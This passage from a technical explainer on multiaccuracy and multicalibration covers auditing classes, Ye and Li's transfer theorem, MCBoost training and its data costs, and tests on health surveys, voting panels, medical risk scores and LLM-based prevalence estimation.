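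Auditing one more group, the patients who take both drugs, reveals the error, because the predictor is 20 points too high for them. Once the average error is zero in all four groups (everybody, takers of A, takers of B and takers of both), the average prediction in every cell is correct. Requiring full multicalibration on the original three groups wouldn't help, because the predictor gives every patient the same prediction, so splitting each group by prediction leaves it unchanged.

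### Choosing the auditing class

A short list of audits can cover many targets. If p has a bias of at most α under each of several weightings, its bias under any linear combination of them is at most α times the sum of the absolute coefficients. Auditing the young and the old is therefore enough to cover every target that differs from the source only in its share of old people. For the target with weights 0.5 and 3, the error is at most (0.5 + 3)α = 3.5α. In the drug example, the density ratio is 0.04 + 0.32x₁ + 0.32x₂ + 2.56x₁x₂, so auditing the extra group as well limits the error to 3.24α.

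The choice of auditing class thus reflects which shifts the team expects. In a test with survey data on voting, Kim and colleagues created artificial targets from two kinds of logistic regression and from a decision tree, which sorts people into groups by yes-or-no questions. A predictor they audited with trees stayed accurate under the tree-based shift but had considerable errors under the logistic ones. Auditing with ridge regression, a form of linear regression that keeps the coefficients small, gave low errors overall.

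One likely reason a linear auditor succeeded there is that the starting predictor was a random forest, which can learn interactions by itself and so leaves the auditor less to correct. The drug example instead starts from a constant, which captures no interactions.

Ye and Li found the opposite ranking in a simulation with strongly curved shifts. Some of their targets consisted of people with an unusually large product of two features, in magnitude, and others gave extra weight to extreme values of one feature or to a small region around one point. Linear auditors and auditors that could only add a constant improved the predictions little, while trees reduced both the bias and the squared error much more. Ye and Li recommend matching the auditor to the likely shifts when the team knows them, and using trees as a safer default when it doesn't. The voting test is some evidence against trees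 as a default, since its logistic shifts were very ordinary.

No auditor can make up for information it doesn't receive. When Ye and Li withheld the gender and ethnicity labels from the audit and didn't split the records by group, even trees left the group biases almost unchanged. A team that expects the share of women to differ between hospitals should give the auditor each patient's sex, even if the predictor doesn't use it.

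### Ye and Li's transfer theorem

Kim and colleagues' theorem measures how well Σ describes the shift. Ye and Li's 2026 version measures how close w is to the class of weightings under which training has removed the bias. This class can be larger than the one the auditor searches. Training corrects the predictor by adding up many multiples of auditing functions. Ye and Li show that, with unlimited data and steps, it removes the bias under every weighting that such sums can approximate. F denotes the class of these weightings.

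For linear functions, or for a fixed list of groups with adjustable constants, adding functions together gives another function in the same class, so F is the class the auditor started with. For trees, F can be far larger, but the trees still need enough splits to capture w. In the drug example, a tree with a single split can use only one drug, so sums of such trees have no interaction between the drugs and remain 0.64 away from w. Trees that split on both drugs can reproduce w exactly.

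In practice the procedure stops early, so some bias remains. The guarantee then depends on the auditor's skill κ, the fraction of the worst remaining bias that it can always find. With a stopping tolerance of α, the bias under a weighting h in F is at most 2α/κ times the root mean square of h. The ratio w in the drug example has a root mean square of 1.64, so with α = 0.01 and κ = 0.5, the bias under w is at most about 6.6 percentage points.

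For averages of outcomes between 0 and 1, the transfer theorem says that, for any h in F, any constant k > 0 and any IPSW weights v,

| Eₜ[p(X)] − μₜ | ≤ Eₛ|w − h/k| + Eₛ|h/k − v| + | Eₛ[v(X) · Y] − μₜ | + α/k

Here α is the largest bias under any weighting in the calibrated class, and the third term on the right is the error of IPSW. Setting v = h/k and k = 1 recovers the earlier result. The new form also covers IPSW weights outside the calibrated class, but the second term then adds to the bound. To bound only the predictor's own error, the two terms with v are unnecessary, because the four-step proof also works with h/k in place of c. The bound is then α/k plus the distance from w to h/k.

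The constant k accounts for the difference between a group and a target that consists of that group. Suppose h is 1 for a group that makes up 2% of the source and 0 for everyone else. Then w for that target is h/0.02 = 50h, so the distance is zero, but the tolerance grows to 50α.

Ye and Li state the general theorem with root-mean-square distances, and allow average distances when the outcomes and predictions are bounded, as they are here. *HappyMap* has a similar bound for prediction intervals, also with a root-mean-square distance. The choice of distance matters when weights are large. If a group that makes up 1% of the source should get a weight of 50 but gets 25, that adds 0.25 to the average distance, but makes the root-mean-square distance at least 2.5. The error can't exceed 1 anyway, so a bound of 2.5 tells us nothing about it.

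A hospital may also want correct averages for groups within its own population, such as old women. Ye and Li show that if the source team audits the product of each plausible density ratio and each group's indicator, the predictor is multiaccurate on the target for those groups, with a tolerance of α plus the distance from w to the nearest plausible ratio. As on the source, this tolerance allows more bias in smaller groups.

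The proof of the theorem's final part, which covers a source that pools several populations, has a gap. Ye and Li assume that the bias is small on the pool as a whole, but then divide each member population's contribution by a different constant, so biases that cancel in the pool may not cancel after the division. The step is valid if the team audits each member population separately, or if the constants are equal. A simpler fix is to treat the pool as one source and let w compare the target with the whole pool. The original theorem then applies unchanged, provided ignorability holds between the pool and the target. Overlap also becomes easier to satisfy, because each kind of patient in the target need only appear in at least one of the pooled populations.

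## How such a predictor is trained, and what it costs in data

The theorem assumes a predictor that is already multiaccurate on the source. The usual way to get one is to train a predictor with standard methods and then correct it. Kim and colleagues did this with *MCBoost*, short for multicalibration boosting. Boosting builds a predictor by adding up a series of corrections. MCBoost uses only the outputs of the starting predictor, which can therefore be a random forest, a neural network or even a constant.

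### One round of MCBoost

The team sets aside labelled records that were not used to train the starting predictor and splits them into a calibration set and a validation set. In its simplest form, a round of the procedure Ye and Li describe goes as follows.

1. Run the current predictor p on the calibration set and compute each record's residual, Y − p(X).
2. Fit a regression that predicts the residuals from the covariates. This regression is the *auditor*. Its output c(x) estimates how much too low p is for people with covariates x.
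3. On the validation set, compute the average of c(X) · (Y − p(X)).
4. If this average is above the tolerance α, change p(x) to p(x) + η · c(x), where η is the step size. Cut off any predictions below 0 or above 1, and go back to step 1.
5. Otherwise, stop.

Suppose the predictor gives everybody 18%, when the true rates are 10% for the young and 50% for the old, and the calibration and validation sets each contain 800 young and 200 old people. By chance, the outcome rates in the calibration set are 9% for the young and 54% for the old, so an auditor that uses age returns −9 and +36 points. In the validation set the rates are 11% and 47%, so the residuals average −7 and +29 points. The average in step 3 is then 0.8 × 0.09 × 0.07 + 0.2 × 0.36 × 0.29 = 0.026. With a step size of 1, the new predictions are 9% and 54%. For the target that is 60% old, the estimate rises from 18% to 36%, compared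 with a true mean of 34%.

In the next round, the calibration residuals average zero in both age groups, so the auditor returns zero and the procedure stops. The predictions are still 1 and 4 points off because of sampling error, which more rounds on the same records can't remove.

The validation set guards against chance patterns. If an auditor has memorised the calibration records, its output barely correlates with the residuals of new records, so the average in step 3 is close to zero.

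The R package mcboost follows much the same loop. By default, it uses a step size of 1, a tolerance of 0.0001 and at most five rounds. When c matches the real bias, the average in step 3 is the mean square of c, so a tolerance of 0.0001 corresponds to a typical bias of one percentage point. Ye and Li divide the average by the root mean square of c before comparing it with α, so the equivalent tolerance on their scale is 0.01.

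Training takes more rounds when the auditor can correct for only one covariate at a time. Suppose 40% of people are old smokers, 40% are young non-smokers, and each of the other two combinations makes up 10%. The outcome rate is 50% for old smokers, 10% for young non-smokers and 30% for everybody else, and the starting predictor gives everybody 30%. On average, its predictions are 16 points too low for the old and for smokers. The first round raises predictions for the old by 16 points and lowers those for the young by 16. Most smokers are old, so this also reduces the smokers' bias to 6.4 points. Correcting for smoking then makes the predictions for the old 3.8 points too high, and correcting those leaves the predictions for smokers 2.3 points too low. After the first round, each new bias is 60% of the last one, so the corrections shrink toward zero. A linear regression on both covariates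 would get all four rates right in one round.

### Auditors and prediction buckets

The auditor determines which shifts the finished predictor can withstand. The table lists four common auditors and applies to each Ye and Li's distinction between a single correction and a sum of many corrections.

| Auditor | One correction | Sum of many corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Indicators for listed groups | A constant for each group | A constant for each group |
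| Ridge regression | A linear function | A linear function |
| Trees with one split | One constant on each side of a cut-off | A separate curve for each covariate |
| Trees with two levels of splits | A constant in each of up to four cells | Curves that also allow pairs of covariates to interact |

Extra rounds allow new kinds of correction only with trees. Ten trees that each split once on age can divide it into 11 bands, and ten trees with two levels of splits can divide people into as many as 4¹⁰ cells, about a million.

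Listing groups in advance can make a crude auditor useful. In Ye and Li's simulation, an auditor that could only add constants did little by itself. When they split the records into four groups by gender and ethnicity, the same auditor noticeably reduced the bias in those groups. The squared error fell much less, since a constant can't correct errors that vary within a group.

To move from multiaccuracy towards multicalibration, MCBoost also sorts records into *buckets* by their current prediction. It fits the auditor separately in each bucket and corrects the bucket with the worst violation. The earlier predictor gave half of the old people 30% and the other half 70%, when the true rate for both halves was 50%. Two buckets divided at 50% are enough to reveal that its predictions are 20 points too low for the first half and 20 points too high for the second.

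The mcboost documentation describes the default settings, which include two buckets, as multiaccuracy. For multicalibration, it recommends ten buckets and additive corrections. More buckets require more data. For example, four groups and four buckets make 16 cells, so 1,000 calibration records leave about 62 per cell. With 62 records, an outcome rate near 50% has a standard error of more than 6 percentage points.

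### Why the corrections come to an end

Correcting one group can spoil the predictions for another, so it isn't obvious that the process ever stops. *HappyMap* proves that it does by following a quantity that falls with every correction, called a *potential*. For ordinary predictions the potential can be the mean squared error. Adding ηc to the predictor changes it as follows:

Eₛ[(Y − p − ηc)²] = Eₛ[(Y − p)²] − 2η · Eₛ[c · (Y − p)] + η² · Eₛ[c²]

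Suppose the audit finds a bias Eₛ[c · (Y − p)] above α, and the mean square of c is at most B. With a step size of α/B, the middle term lowers the mean squared error by more than 2α²/B and the last term raises it by at most α²/B, so each correction lowers the error by at least α²/B. Clipping predictions to the range from 0 to 1 never raises the error, because the outcome is always in that range. The error starts at no more than 1 and can't go below 0, so there are at most B/α² corrections.

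With α = 0.01 and B = 1, that means at most 10,000 rounds. Training takes far fewer if it starts from a reasonable predictor. The predictor that gives everybody 18% has a mean squared error of 0.1476, and even the true rates have an error of 0.122, because outcomes vary among people of the same age. Training can therefore remove at most 0.0256, which limits it to 256 rounds. One full-sized step based on the exact rates would remove the whole 0.0256.

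*HappyMap* states the result for a general class of error measures, including ones for prediction intervals. Its proof states a gain per round that is twice what its inequalities give, but the number of rounds is still of order 1/α².

This argument covers only the number of rounds, not the work of finding a violation in each one. *HappyMap* notes that this search is at least as hard as *agnostic learning*, which means finding the best rule in a class even if no rule fits the data perfectly. *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* points out that agnostic learners for groups defined by a linear threshold are hard to obtain in theory but usually easy to construct in practice through ordinary training.

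A practical auditor can still miss a large violation. In the earlier two-drug example, the constant prediction of 40% is 20 points off for every patient, but a tree has to split on both drugs to find the error. Tree-growing programs usually choose one split at a time. If the program requires every split to improve the fit, it stops before making the first one, and MCBoost then stops too.

### Where the corrections lead

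Ye and Li also show that, with unlimited data and rounds, MCBoost approaches the predictor with the lowest expected squared error among those of the form p₀ + h. Here p₀ is the starting predictor, h is in F, and F is again the class of functions that sums of corrections can approximate. This limit is the *projection* of the true outcome rate onto the set of reachable predictors, meaning the predictor in that set closest to the true rate. If F is small, the starting predictor matters, because linear corrections, for example, can't add interactions that p₀ lacks.

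For squared error, the gap to the limit also shrinks by at least a fixed proportion every round if the auditor always finds at least a fraction κ of the worst remaining bias. The number of rounds then grows only with the logarithm of 1/α, far more slowly than 1/α². In the example with age and smoking, each round after the first removes 64% of the remaining removable squared error. An auditor that misses a violation entirely, like the tree in the drug example, doesn't meet the condition.

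With limited data, later corrections start to fit noise, so it helps to stop early. Ye and Li found that the best stopping point depended on the sum of the step sizes, so halving the step size roughly doubled the best number of rounds. With more data, the best stopping point came later and its exact position mattered less. Three-fold cross-validation, which tests a predictor on each third of the data after correcting it on the other two thirds, worked well for choosing the stopping point across their settings. Stopping when the error on a separate monitoring set no longer improved did slightly worse, because it required setting data aside.

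Their simulation also showed a trade-off between calibration and accuracy. Dividing the records into more groups and buckets improved calibration but could slightly raise the overall squared error. At its best stopping point, MCBoost was generally more accurate than the uncorrected predictor and less accurate than ordinary boosting, which is designed only to lower squared error. The trade-off seems to come from limited data, since *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) explains that the original multicalibration procedure can only lower the expected squared loss, though it makes the model more complex.

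Early stopping is a particular risk for universal adaptability. Suppose a group makes up 1% of the source and the predictions for it are 30 points too low. Correcting them lowers the mean squared error by only 0.0009, so a rule based on overall error might stop training before they are corrected. In a target where half the people belong to that group, the same bias makes the estimate 15 points too low. A team that expects such targets should check the weighted errors before it stops training.

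### How many records it takes

Collina, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration*, determined how the amount of data needed grows with the required accuracy. To measure a predictor's error on a group, they take the bias at each prediction value, weight it by the share of the population that is in the group and receives that prediction, and add up the absolute values. The multicalibration error is the largest of these sums across the groups. Reducing it to ε takes about ε⁻³ records, ignoring logarithmic factors.

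Marginal calibration, which is calibration over the whole population, takes only about ε⁻² samples for an error of ε. A team can achieve it by estimating the average outcome and predicting that for everyone. Halving the error takes four times as much data for marginal calibration and eight times as much for multicalibration.

The exponent 3 comes from a case where a covariate has roughly 1/ε values and the outcome rate rises from each value to the next. Collina and colleagues construct a small collection of groups for which any multicalibrated predictor must come close to the true rate for most of these values. Estimating one rate to within ε takes on the order of ε⁻² records, and there are about 1/ε rates, so the total is on the order of ε⁻³. With ε = 0.01, that is roughly 100 rates with 10,000 records each, or a million records.

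The result applies when the number of groups may grow as ε shrinks. It can grow as fast as any fixed power of 1/ε, but much slower growth is enough for the lower bound. If the groups stay fixed, about ε⁻² records suffice, because k groups divide the population into at most 2ᵏ cells and the team can estimate one rate for each cell. This is practical with five groups, which make at most 32 cells, but less so with twenty overlapping groups, which can make over a million.

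The new result closes a wide gap between the upper and lower bounds on how much data is needed. On the same error scale, the original 2018 algorithm's guarantee required about ε⁻⁷ samples, so halving the error would have taken 128 times as much data. The best previous lower bound, from Gibbs and Tibshirani, was ε^(−5/2) and covered only deterministic predictors. The new lower bound of ε⁻³ also covers randomized predictors.

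Estimating a target average takes less data, because the theorem requires only multiaccuracy. For a fixed auditor, Ye and Li's sample bound grows as 1/α². Adding groups to the audit takes relatively little extra data. Among 1,000 unbiased groups, the largest chance deviation is typically between three and four standard errors, so a somewhat larger sample is enough to rule out false alarms. Protecting small groups still takes a lot of data, for the reasons given earlier.

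Reusing the validation set requires much less data than drawing a new one for every round. With new sets, the data needed grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so 30 rounds of 10,000 records each would take 300,000 records. *HappyMap* allows either fresh samples or special statistical techniques for reusing the same ones.

A hospital may want to predict how much the length of stays varies, as well as the average. Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties*, show that variance can't always be multicalibrated alone. Suppose one kind of patient always stays one day and another always stays two. The variance is zero for each kind but 1/4 for an equal mix. A predictor of variance alone that is right for each kind predicts zero for everyone, which is wrong for the mix. Predicting the mean as well solves this because the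 two kinds then get different predictions. Predicting several quantities takes more data, about ε⁻⁴ records for two linked quantities, such as the mean and the mean absolute deviation, and about ε⁻⁵ for the mean, variance and skewness together.

### Whether ordinary training is already enough

If a weighting with a mean square of at most 1 reveals a bias above α, some correction would lower the mean squared error by at least α². So if no correction to the trained model would lower the error by more than 0.0001, no such weighting can reveal a bias above one percentage point. A model that minimises its loss well enough over a rich enough class of models is therefore multiaccurate without further work. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* extends this kind of reasoning to multicalibration, but *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* cautions that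 such proofs assume an idealised training procedure.

*When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* also tested the question on five tabular, two text and two image datasets. It defined between 10 and 20 overlapping groups for each dataset and ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times, using the one from 2018 and a newer family based on games between two learning procedures. The table gives some of the results for the worst-off group's calibration error, in percentage points. Calibration error is roughly the average gap between predictions and outcome rates. MEPS is a US survey of medical expenditure. Isotonic regression is a simple standard correction that maps old predictions to new ones along a single rising curve, without using groups.

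| Starting model and data | No correction | Better multicalibration algorithm | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, MEPS | 8.3 | 10.1 | 8.4 |
| Logistic regression, MEPS | 8.3 | 9.0 | 9.7 |
| Small neural network, MEPS | 8.6 | 7.6 | 8.9 |
| Support vector machine, MEPS | 18.6 | 10.4 | 21.8 |
| Naive Bayes, MEPS | 28.7 | 10.4 | 12.2 |
| Language model, online comments | 6.0 | 4.3 | 3.2 |
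| Neural network, product reviews | 9.4 | 4.7 | 7.8 |

Multicalibration did not improve the first three models by a statistically significant amount, and it increased the random forest's error. Such models also gained at most about one point on three other tabular datasets, but they gained 3 to 7 points on mortgage applications. Models that tend to be poorly calibrated, such as naive Bayes, improved a lot, though isotonic regression often did nearly as well. For text and images, the 2018 algorithm reduced the worst group's error in five cases out of six. In one image model for tissue slides, that error fell from 7 points to 2.

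The figure 10.4 appears twice in the table because the 2018 algorithm's results on MEPS are identical for all six starting models tested. The selection probably picked one of the settings that gave all the data to the correction step and none to the starting model. The accuracy is 83.5% in all six cases, barely better than the 83% or so achieved by always predicting the more common outcome.

Setting data aside can reduce accuracy in less extreme cases too. For a neural network on the mortgage data, holding out 10% of the training data gave the best accuracy. Holding out 40% gave the lowest worst-group error, but accuracy was about 2 points lower. Reusing the training data for the correction worked for most models on the mortgage data, but on credit card defaults it often raised the worst group's error by 5 to 10 points.

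Small groups also make these errors hard to measure. *Measuring multi-calibration* (Guy, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) shows that estimates from finite samples can be mainly noise unless the measure accounts for the noise in each group. The experiments above allowed groups as small as 0.5% of a dataset, or about 55 people in MEPS, which has 11,079 records. With an outcome rate of 17%, sampling error in a group of that size has a standard deviation of about 5 points. Some of the 8-point errors in the table may therefore be noise, which no correction could remove.

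Evidence from larger datasets is more favourable to post-processing. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) presents a method from Meta that fits boosted trees to the covariates and the current prediction. Because the trees can split on the prediction, the method needs neither fixed buckets nor a predefined list of groups. It repeats the fit until the loss on a validation set stops falling, and returns the original predictor if the first round increases that loss.

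MCGrad reduced the multicalibration error of logistic regression by an average of 56.1% across 11 datasets, compared with 9.6% for isotonic regression and 1.4% for the 2018 algorithm. The reduction was only 2.8% on MEPS and 4% on credit card defaults, which agrees with the earlier experiments, but it was 93% on an employment dataset with 3.2 million records. When MCGrad was limited to a single round, the error more than doubled on six of the datasets. The best number of rounds was between 20 and 35 on four of the large datasets.

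Part of this gain may come from the weak starting model, since logistic regression can't represent curves or interactions unless someone adds them. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) tests a different kind of model, correcting the scores that language models give when they grade other models' answers. In all 14 combinations of dataset and bias, the multicalibration method MCGrad had lower group errors than two corrections that ignore groups. Two other multicalibration methods sometimes did no better than those corrections, mostly on the two smallest datasets.

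Meta's own systems were a harder test because many of their models were already strong. Tax and colleagues ran live comparisons on 27 models that used boosted trees and a standard correction that didn't use groups. Replacing that correction with MCGrad significantly improved 24 of them. On a second platform, MCGrad reduced the overall calibration error of 86% of 120 models, but for the worst-affected tenth, the error rose by at least 7.56%. Tax and colleagues examined a sample of the failures and traced most of them to mistakes in how engineers had defined the training and test data. In some cases, the two sets clearly came from different populations. MCGrad's validation step couldn't detect this because it uses a random part of the training data.

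## Tests on surveys, patients and texts

Tests of universal adaptability need a target that differs from the source. Kim and colleagues ran two such tests in their 2022 article, one with a pair of real surveys and the other with artificial targets whose distance from the source they could control.

### Mortality in two health surveys

The source was the third US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), with 20,050 adults surveyed from 1988 to 1994. The target was the 1994 National Health Interview Survey (NHIS), with 19,738 adults and survey weights. Black and Hispanic people made up 56% of the NHANES sample but 20% of the weighted NHIS. Death certificates showed who in either survey had died within 15 years, so Kim and colleagues could check every estimate. The ten covariates were age, sex, ethnicity, marital status, education, family income, region, smoking, health and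 body mass index.

They estimated the death rate for the whole target and for twelve demographic groups within it, using these methods:

- The source mean is the death rate of the same group in NHANES, with no adjustment.
- IPSW uses either one propensity model for the two surveys or a separate model for each group.
- The plain forest is a random forest trained on NHANES and averaged over the NHIS records.
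- The corrected forest is a random forest after MCBoost with a ridge regression auditor. It also uses only NHANES for training.
- The hybrid is a forest trained on NHANES records that a propensity model has weighted to resemble NHIS, so it needs target data before training.

The table gives the errors in percentage points. Positive numbers mean that the estimate was too high.

| Group | True rate (%) | Source mean | IPSW, one model | IPSW, model per group | Hybrid | Plain forest | Corrected forest |
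|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 17.57 | 10.10 | 2.37 | – | 0.35 | 1.11 | 0.52 |
| Male | 18.77 | 11.80 | 2.51 | 0.91 | −1.34 | −0.34 | 0.11 |
| Female | 16.48 | 8.63 | 2.40 | 3.99 | 1.89 | 2.43 | 0.90 |
| Age 18–24 | 2.23 | 1.57 | 0.00 | −0.39 | 5.18 | 6.03 | 1.76 |
| Age 25–44 | 3.86 | 1.84 | −0.20 | −0.41 | 0.29 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Age 45–64 | 17.66 | 5.05 | −0.75 | −0.41 | 0.04 | 0.86 | −0.29 |
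| Age 65–69 | 45.52 | 3.09 | −4.23 | −5.23 | −5.40 | −3.52 | −1.99 |
| Age 70–74 | 60.03 | 4.21 | −1.36 | 0.47 | −4.07 | −3.02 | 0.61 |
| Age 75+ | 86.25 | 4.22 | 3.53 | 2.85 | −0.25 | 0.51 | 2.19 |
| White | 18.70 | 18.55 | 3.53 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 1.03 | 0.69 |
| Black | 18.94 | 4.14 | −4.00 | −0.48 | −1.30 | −0.66 | −0.52 |
| Hispanic | 10.18 | 8.20 | 1.73 | 0.48 | 2.84 | 2.91 | 1.55 |
| Other | 8.96 | 6.66 | −0.02 | −3.54 | 2.44 | 3.52 | −2.06 |
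| Average size, 12 groups | | 6.50 | 2.02 | 1.66 | 2.10 | 2.14 | 1.11 |

For the population as a whole, most of the improvement came from ordinary training. The corrected forest is 9.58 points closer to the truth than the source mean, and the plain forest accounts for 8.99 of those points. The plain forest also has less than half the error of IPSW, so for this target it meets the inequality in the definition of universal adaptability without any correction. IPSW was a fairly weak baseline here. Applying the source's death rate for each age group to the target's age mix, as in the earlier calculation, leaves an error of 3.0 points, and IPSW with ten covariates only reduces this to 2.37.

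The correction makes a bigger difference within the groups, where it reduces the average absolute error from 2.14 to 1.11 points and lowers the error in eleven of the twelve. The definition gives another way to measure the gain. Take each group as a target and the IPSW model fitted to that group as the competitor. The plain forest then satisfies the inequality in every group only if the allowance β is at least 5.6 points, compared with 1.4 for the corrected forest. Both figures come from the group aged 18 to 24.

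For these young adults, the plain forest predicts a death rate of 8.3%, almost four times the true rate of 2.2%. Correcting the forest with MCBoost lowers the prediction to 4.0%, but the unadjusted NHANES rate for the same age group is slightly closer, at 3.8%. IPSW with one model gets the rate almost exactly right.

The correction raises the error for people aged 75 and over from 0.51 to 2.19 points. The plain forest may have been accurate for this group by chance. Random forests average over similar records, which tends to pull extreme predictions toward the middle, and this one predicts higher rates for the youngest group and lower rates for the oldest than the corrected version. Both IPSW estimates for the oldest group are about 3 points too high, which suggests that old people in NHIS died somewhat less often than apparently similar people in NHANES. If so, the plain forest's predictions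 were too low for the source and therefore about right for the target. MCBoost uses only source data, so it would have corrected the underestimate in the source and thereby increased the error in the target.

The hybrid has the lowest overall error, 0.35, but only because its errors cancel. Its estimate is 1.34 points too low for men and 1.89 points too high for women, and its average error across the groups is nearly twice that of the corrected forest. An analyst who needed only the national death rate might still prefer the hybrid.

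Chance explains some of the differences in the table. Only about 310 people in NHANES are in the "other" ethnic category, so their observed death rate has a standard error of about 2 points, as large as the corrected forest's error for that group. Every adjusted estimate for the 65–69 group is 2 to 5 points too low. The NHIS death rate for that group has a standard error of at least 1.5 points, which affects all the methods' errors equally because they are compared with the same rate.

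The twelve groups overlap and come from a single pair of surveys, so they provide much less evidence than twelve separate targets would. Kim and colleagues also had covariates, recorded in both surveys, that predict death well. One of them, age, explains most of the gap between the two death rates, so any method that uses age well will do well on this test. A hospital can't expect the same accuracy when it predicts an outcome that depends on unrecorded features, such as how closely patients follow their treatment.

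### Voting under growing shifts

The second test used data from the Pew Research Center on whether people had voted in the 2014 US midterm election. The source data were 31,319 interviews from online panels that anyone could join, and the reference data were 20,000 records from high-quality surveys. The covariates were age, sex, education, ethnicity and census division.

Kim and colleagues fitted a propensity model to the difference between the panel and the reference, used it to compute weights and raised each weight to a power q. According to their slides, they then sampled from the panel with these weights to create the target. With q = 0 the target has the same mix as the panel, with q = 1 it imitates the estimated difference from the reference, and higher values exaggerate that difference. At q = 3, a weight of 4 becomes 64 and a weight of 1/4 becomes 1/64.

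They repeated this with three propensity models: a logistic regression with linear terms, one that added pairwise interactions between covariates, and a decision tree.

| Method | Result as the shift grows |
|---|---|
| Source mean | Bias grows in proportion to q under all three models |
| IPSW | Almost no bias even at extreme shifts, but high variance, especially under the logistic shifts |
| IPSW with trimmed weights | Much lower variance, but larger errors at extreme shifts |
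| Plain forest | Bias grows in proportion to q, though slowly under the tree shift |
| Hybrid forest | Less bias than the plain forest, but still a considerable amount under the logistic shifts |
| Forest corrected with ridge regression | Low error overall, competitive with IPSW, with moderate variance |
| Forest corrected with trees | Low error under the tree shift, considerable error under the logistic shifts |

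The two IPSW rows show the usual trade-off in trimming. Limiting the largest weights makes the estimate more stable but leaves the reweighted source with too few of the people who are most common in the target. The ridge-corrected forest avoided the worst of both problems without seeing the targets.

The plain forest looks much weaker in this test than in the mortality test. Its bias keeps growing as the shift grows, while the ridge-corrected version's estimates stay close to the truth. The correction therefore seems to matter most when the target is far from the source, which is also when a source team is least likely to notice a problem in its ordinary accuracy figures. The plain forest does best under the tree shift, probably because a forest consists of trees and already has small average errors in groups that a tree can describe.

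The tree auditor's failure is the most useful negative result in the article. The two corrected forests used the same source data and the same kind of starting model, and differed only in the auditor. A team with no outcomes from the target couldn't have compared the auditors' errors there, so it might easily have published the worse predictor.

A source team could run much the same experiment before publishing. The artificial targets contain only people from the source panel, so the team could set aside some labelled records, resample them with various plausible weights and see how far each predictor's estimates drift. This test would have revealed the tree auditor's weakness under logistic shifts, but it would not help with shifts the team didn't think to simulate.

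The same design makes the test easier than real use. Because the target's members come from the panel, ignorability and overlap hold by construction. The experiment therefore tests whether the auditor is rich enough and whether the estimates are stable, but not what happens when ignorability or overlap fails. The first kind of shift also suits IPSW. Raising the weights of a linear logistic model to a power gives the weights of another linear logistic model, so the analyst's propensity model can describe the shift exactly at every intensity.

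With a real reference population, even the interview method can cause concept shift. *Combining Non-probability and Probability Survey Samples Through Mass Imputation* (2018) compared ordinary imputation with inverse probability weighting on a nonprobability sample. It notes that the imputed estimate reflects the interview mode of the sample used to fit the outcome model. If people admit on an online form that they didn't vote but tell a human interviewer that they did, a model trained on the online answers will estimate what the target population would have said online. That estimate may well be more accurate, but it will look like an error when compared with the interviewers' data.

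The 2018 comparison also supports the finding that plain imputation can be hard to improve on. It reports that the bias of mass imputation can be small even when the outcome model is misspecified, and argues that analysts can use subject knowledge to build a good outcome model. Knowledge about why people join an online panel is often harder to get.

### Medical predictions in changed populations

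A risk score that doctors use for individual patients may be right on average across a hospital but wrong for, say, poor women over 70. Barda, Yona and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing bias in prediction models by improving subpopulation calibration*, examined this problem in two established scores, the Pooled Cohort Equations for cardiovascular disease and the FRAX tool for fractures. They adapted a recalibration algorithm to correct the predictions for subpopulations defined by combinations of features.

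An overlapping team later tested whether such corrections still work when the population changes. In *Multiaccuracy for Subpopulation Calibration Over Distribution Shift in Medical Prediction Models*, Kapash, Barda and colleagues (2025) write that theory had suggested they would, but that nobody had studied the question empirically. They trained prediction models on real medical data and applied a form of multiaccuracy to intersecting groups defined by features such as age, gender and socioeconomic status. They then tested the models on patients from a different distribution. One experiment simulated a shift in place and time, and the other a shift caused by migration.

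They measured *calibration in the large*, which compares a group's average prediction with its actual outcome rate. Averaged over the two experiments, the correction reduced the mean error in the target by 71.8% and the corresponding variance measure by 70.7%. The correction in the NHANES test reduced the average group error by 48%.

These percentages are relative, so they don't directly measure accuracy. A 71.8% reduction could be from 5 points to 1.4, which would matter to patients near a treatment threshold, or from 0.5 points to 0.14, which would matter to very few patients. The baseline is also the same model before correction, so the figures show that multiaccuracy helps after a shift, but not how it compares with reweighting for the particular target, which is the comparison in the definition of universal adaptability.

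The result is still informative because the correction could have failed to carry over. The mix of people within each group may have changed, and real patients from another place or time may have different outcome rates for reasons that no covariate records. The 72% reduction suggests that neither problem undid most of the benefit in these two experiments.

### How common is a category?

Many researchers use a classifier to estimate how common something is, such as a disease in a city or hate speech on a website. This task, called *prevalence estimation*, is the same as estimating a target mean when the outcome is 1 for cases in the category and 0 for all others. Linder, Leeper and colleagues (2026) applied multicalibration to this task in *Unbiased Prevalence Estimation with Multicalibrated LLMs*, with particular attention to large language models that label texts.

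The usual correction relies on the classifier's error rates. Researchers measure on labelled data how often it finds a real case and how often it raises a false alarm, then calculate

prevalence = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

This works if the two rates are the same in the target. Linder and colleagues show that covariate shift can change them, even when the classifier's output for each text stays the same.

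Suppose a language model flags texts that attack a political opponent. The labelled sample is half speeches and half social media posts, and 20% of the speeches and 60% of the posts contain an attack. The model catches 90% of the attacks in speeches and 60% of those in posts, and it wrongly flags 10% of harmless texts of either kind. Overall, it catches 67.5% of attacks, because most of them are in posts.

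In a country where 90% of the texts are speeches and everything else is unchanged, the true prevalence is 24% and the model flags 27.4% of the texts. The formula turns this into 30.3%, which is further from the truth than the raw count. Most attacks in this country are in speeches, where the model catches a larger share of them, so its detection rate is 82.5%, higher than the formula assumes.

Calibrating the model on the whole labelled sample doesn't help either. In that sample, 81.8% of the flagged texts and 19.4% of the others contain an attack, and applying these rates to the new country gives an estimate of 36.5%. If the researchers instead calibrate the model separately for speeches and posts, they get the correct 24%.

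Suppose instead that attacks become rarer everywhere, falling from 40% to 20% of all texts, while attacks and harmless texts each look the same as before. The detection and false alarm rates then stay the same, but the chance that a given speech or post contains an attack falls, which is concept shift in the sense used here.

| Estimate | More speeches (truth 24%) | Fewer attacks (truth 20%) |
|---|---|---|
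| Share flagged | 27.4% | 21.5% |
| Corrected for overall error rates | 30.3% | 20.0% |
| Calibrated on the whole sample | 36.5% | 32.8% |
| Calibrated for speeches and posts separately | 24.0% | 30.6% |

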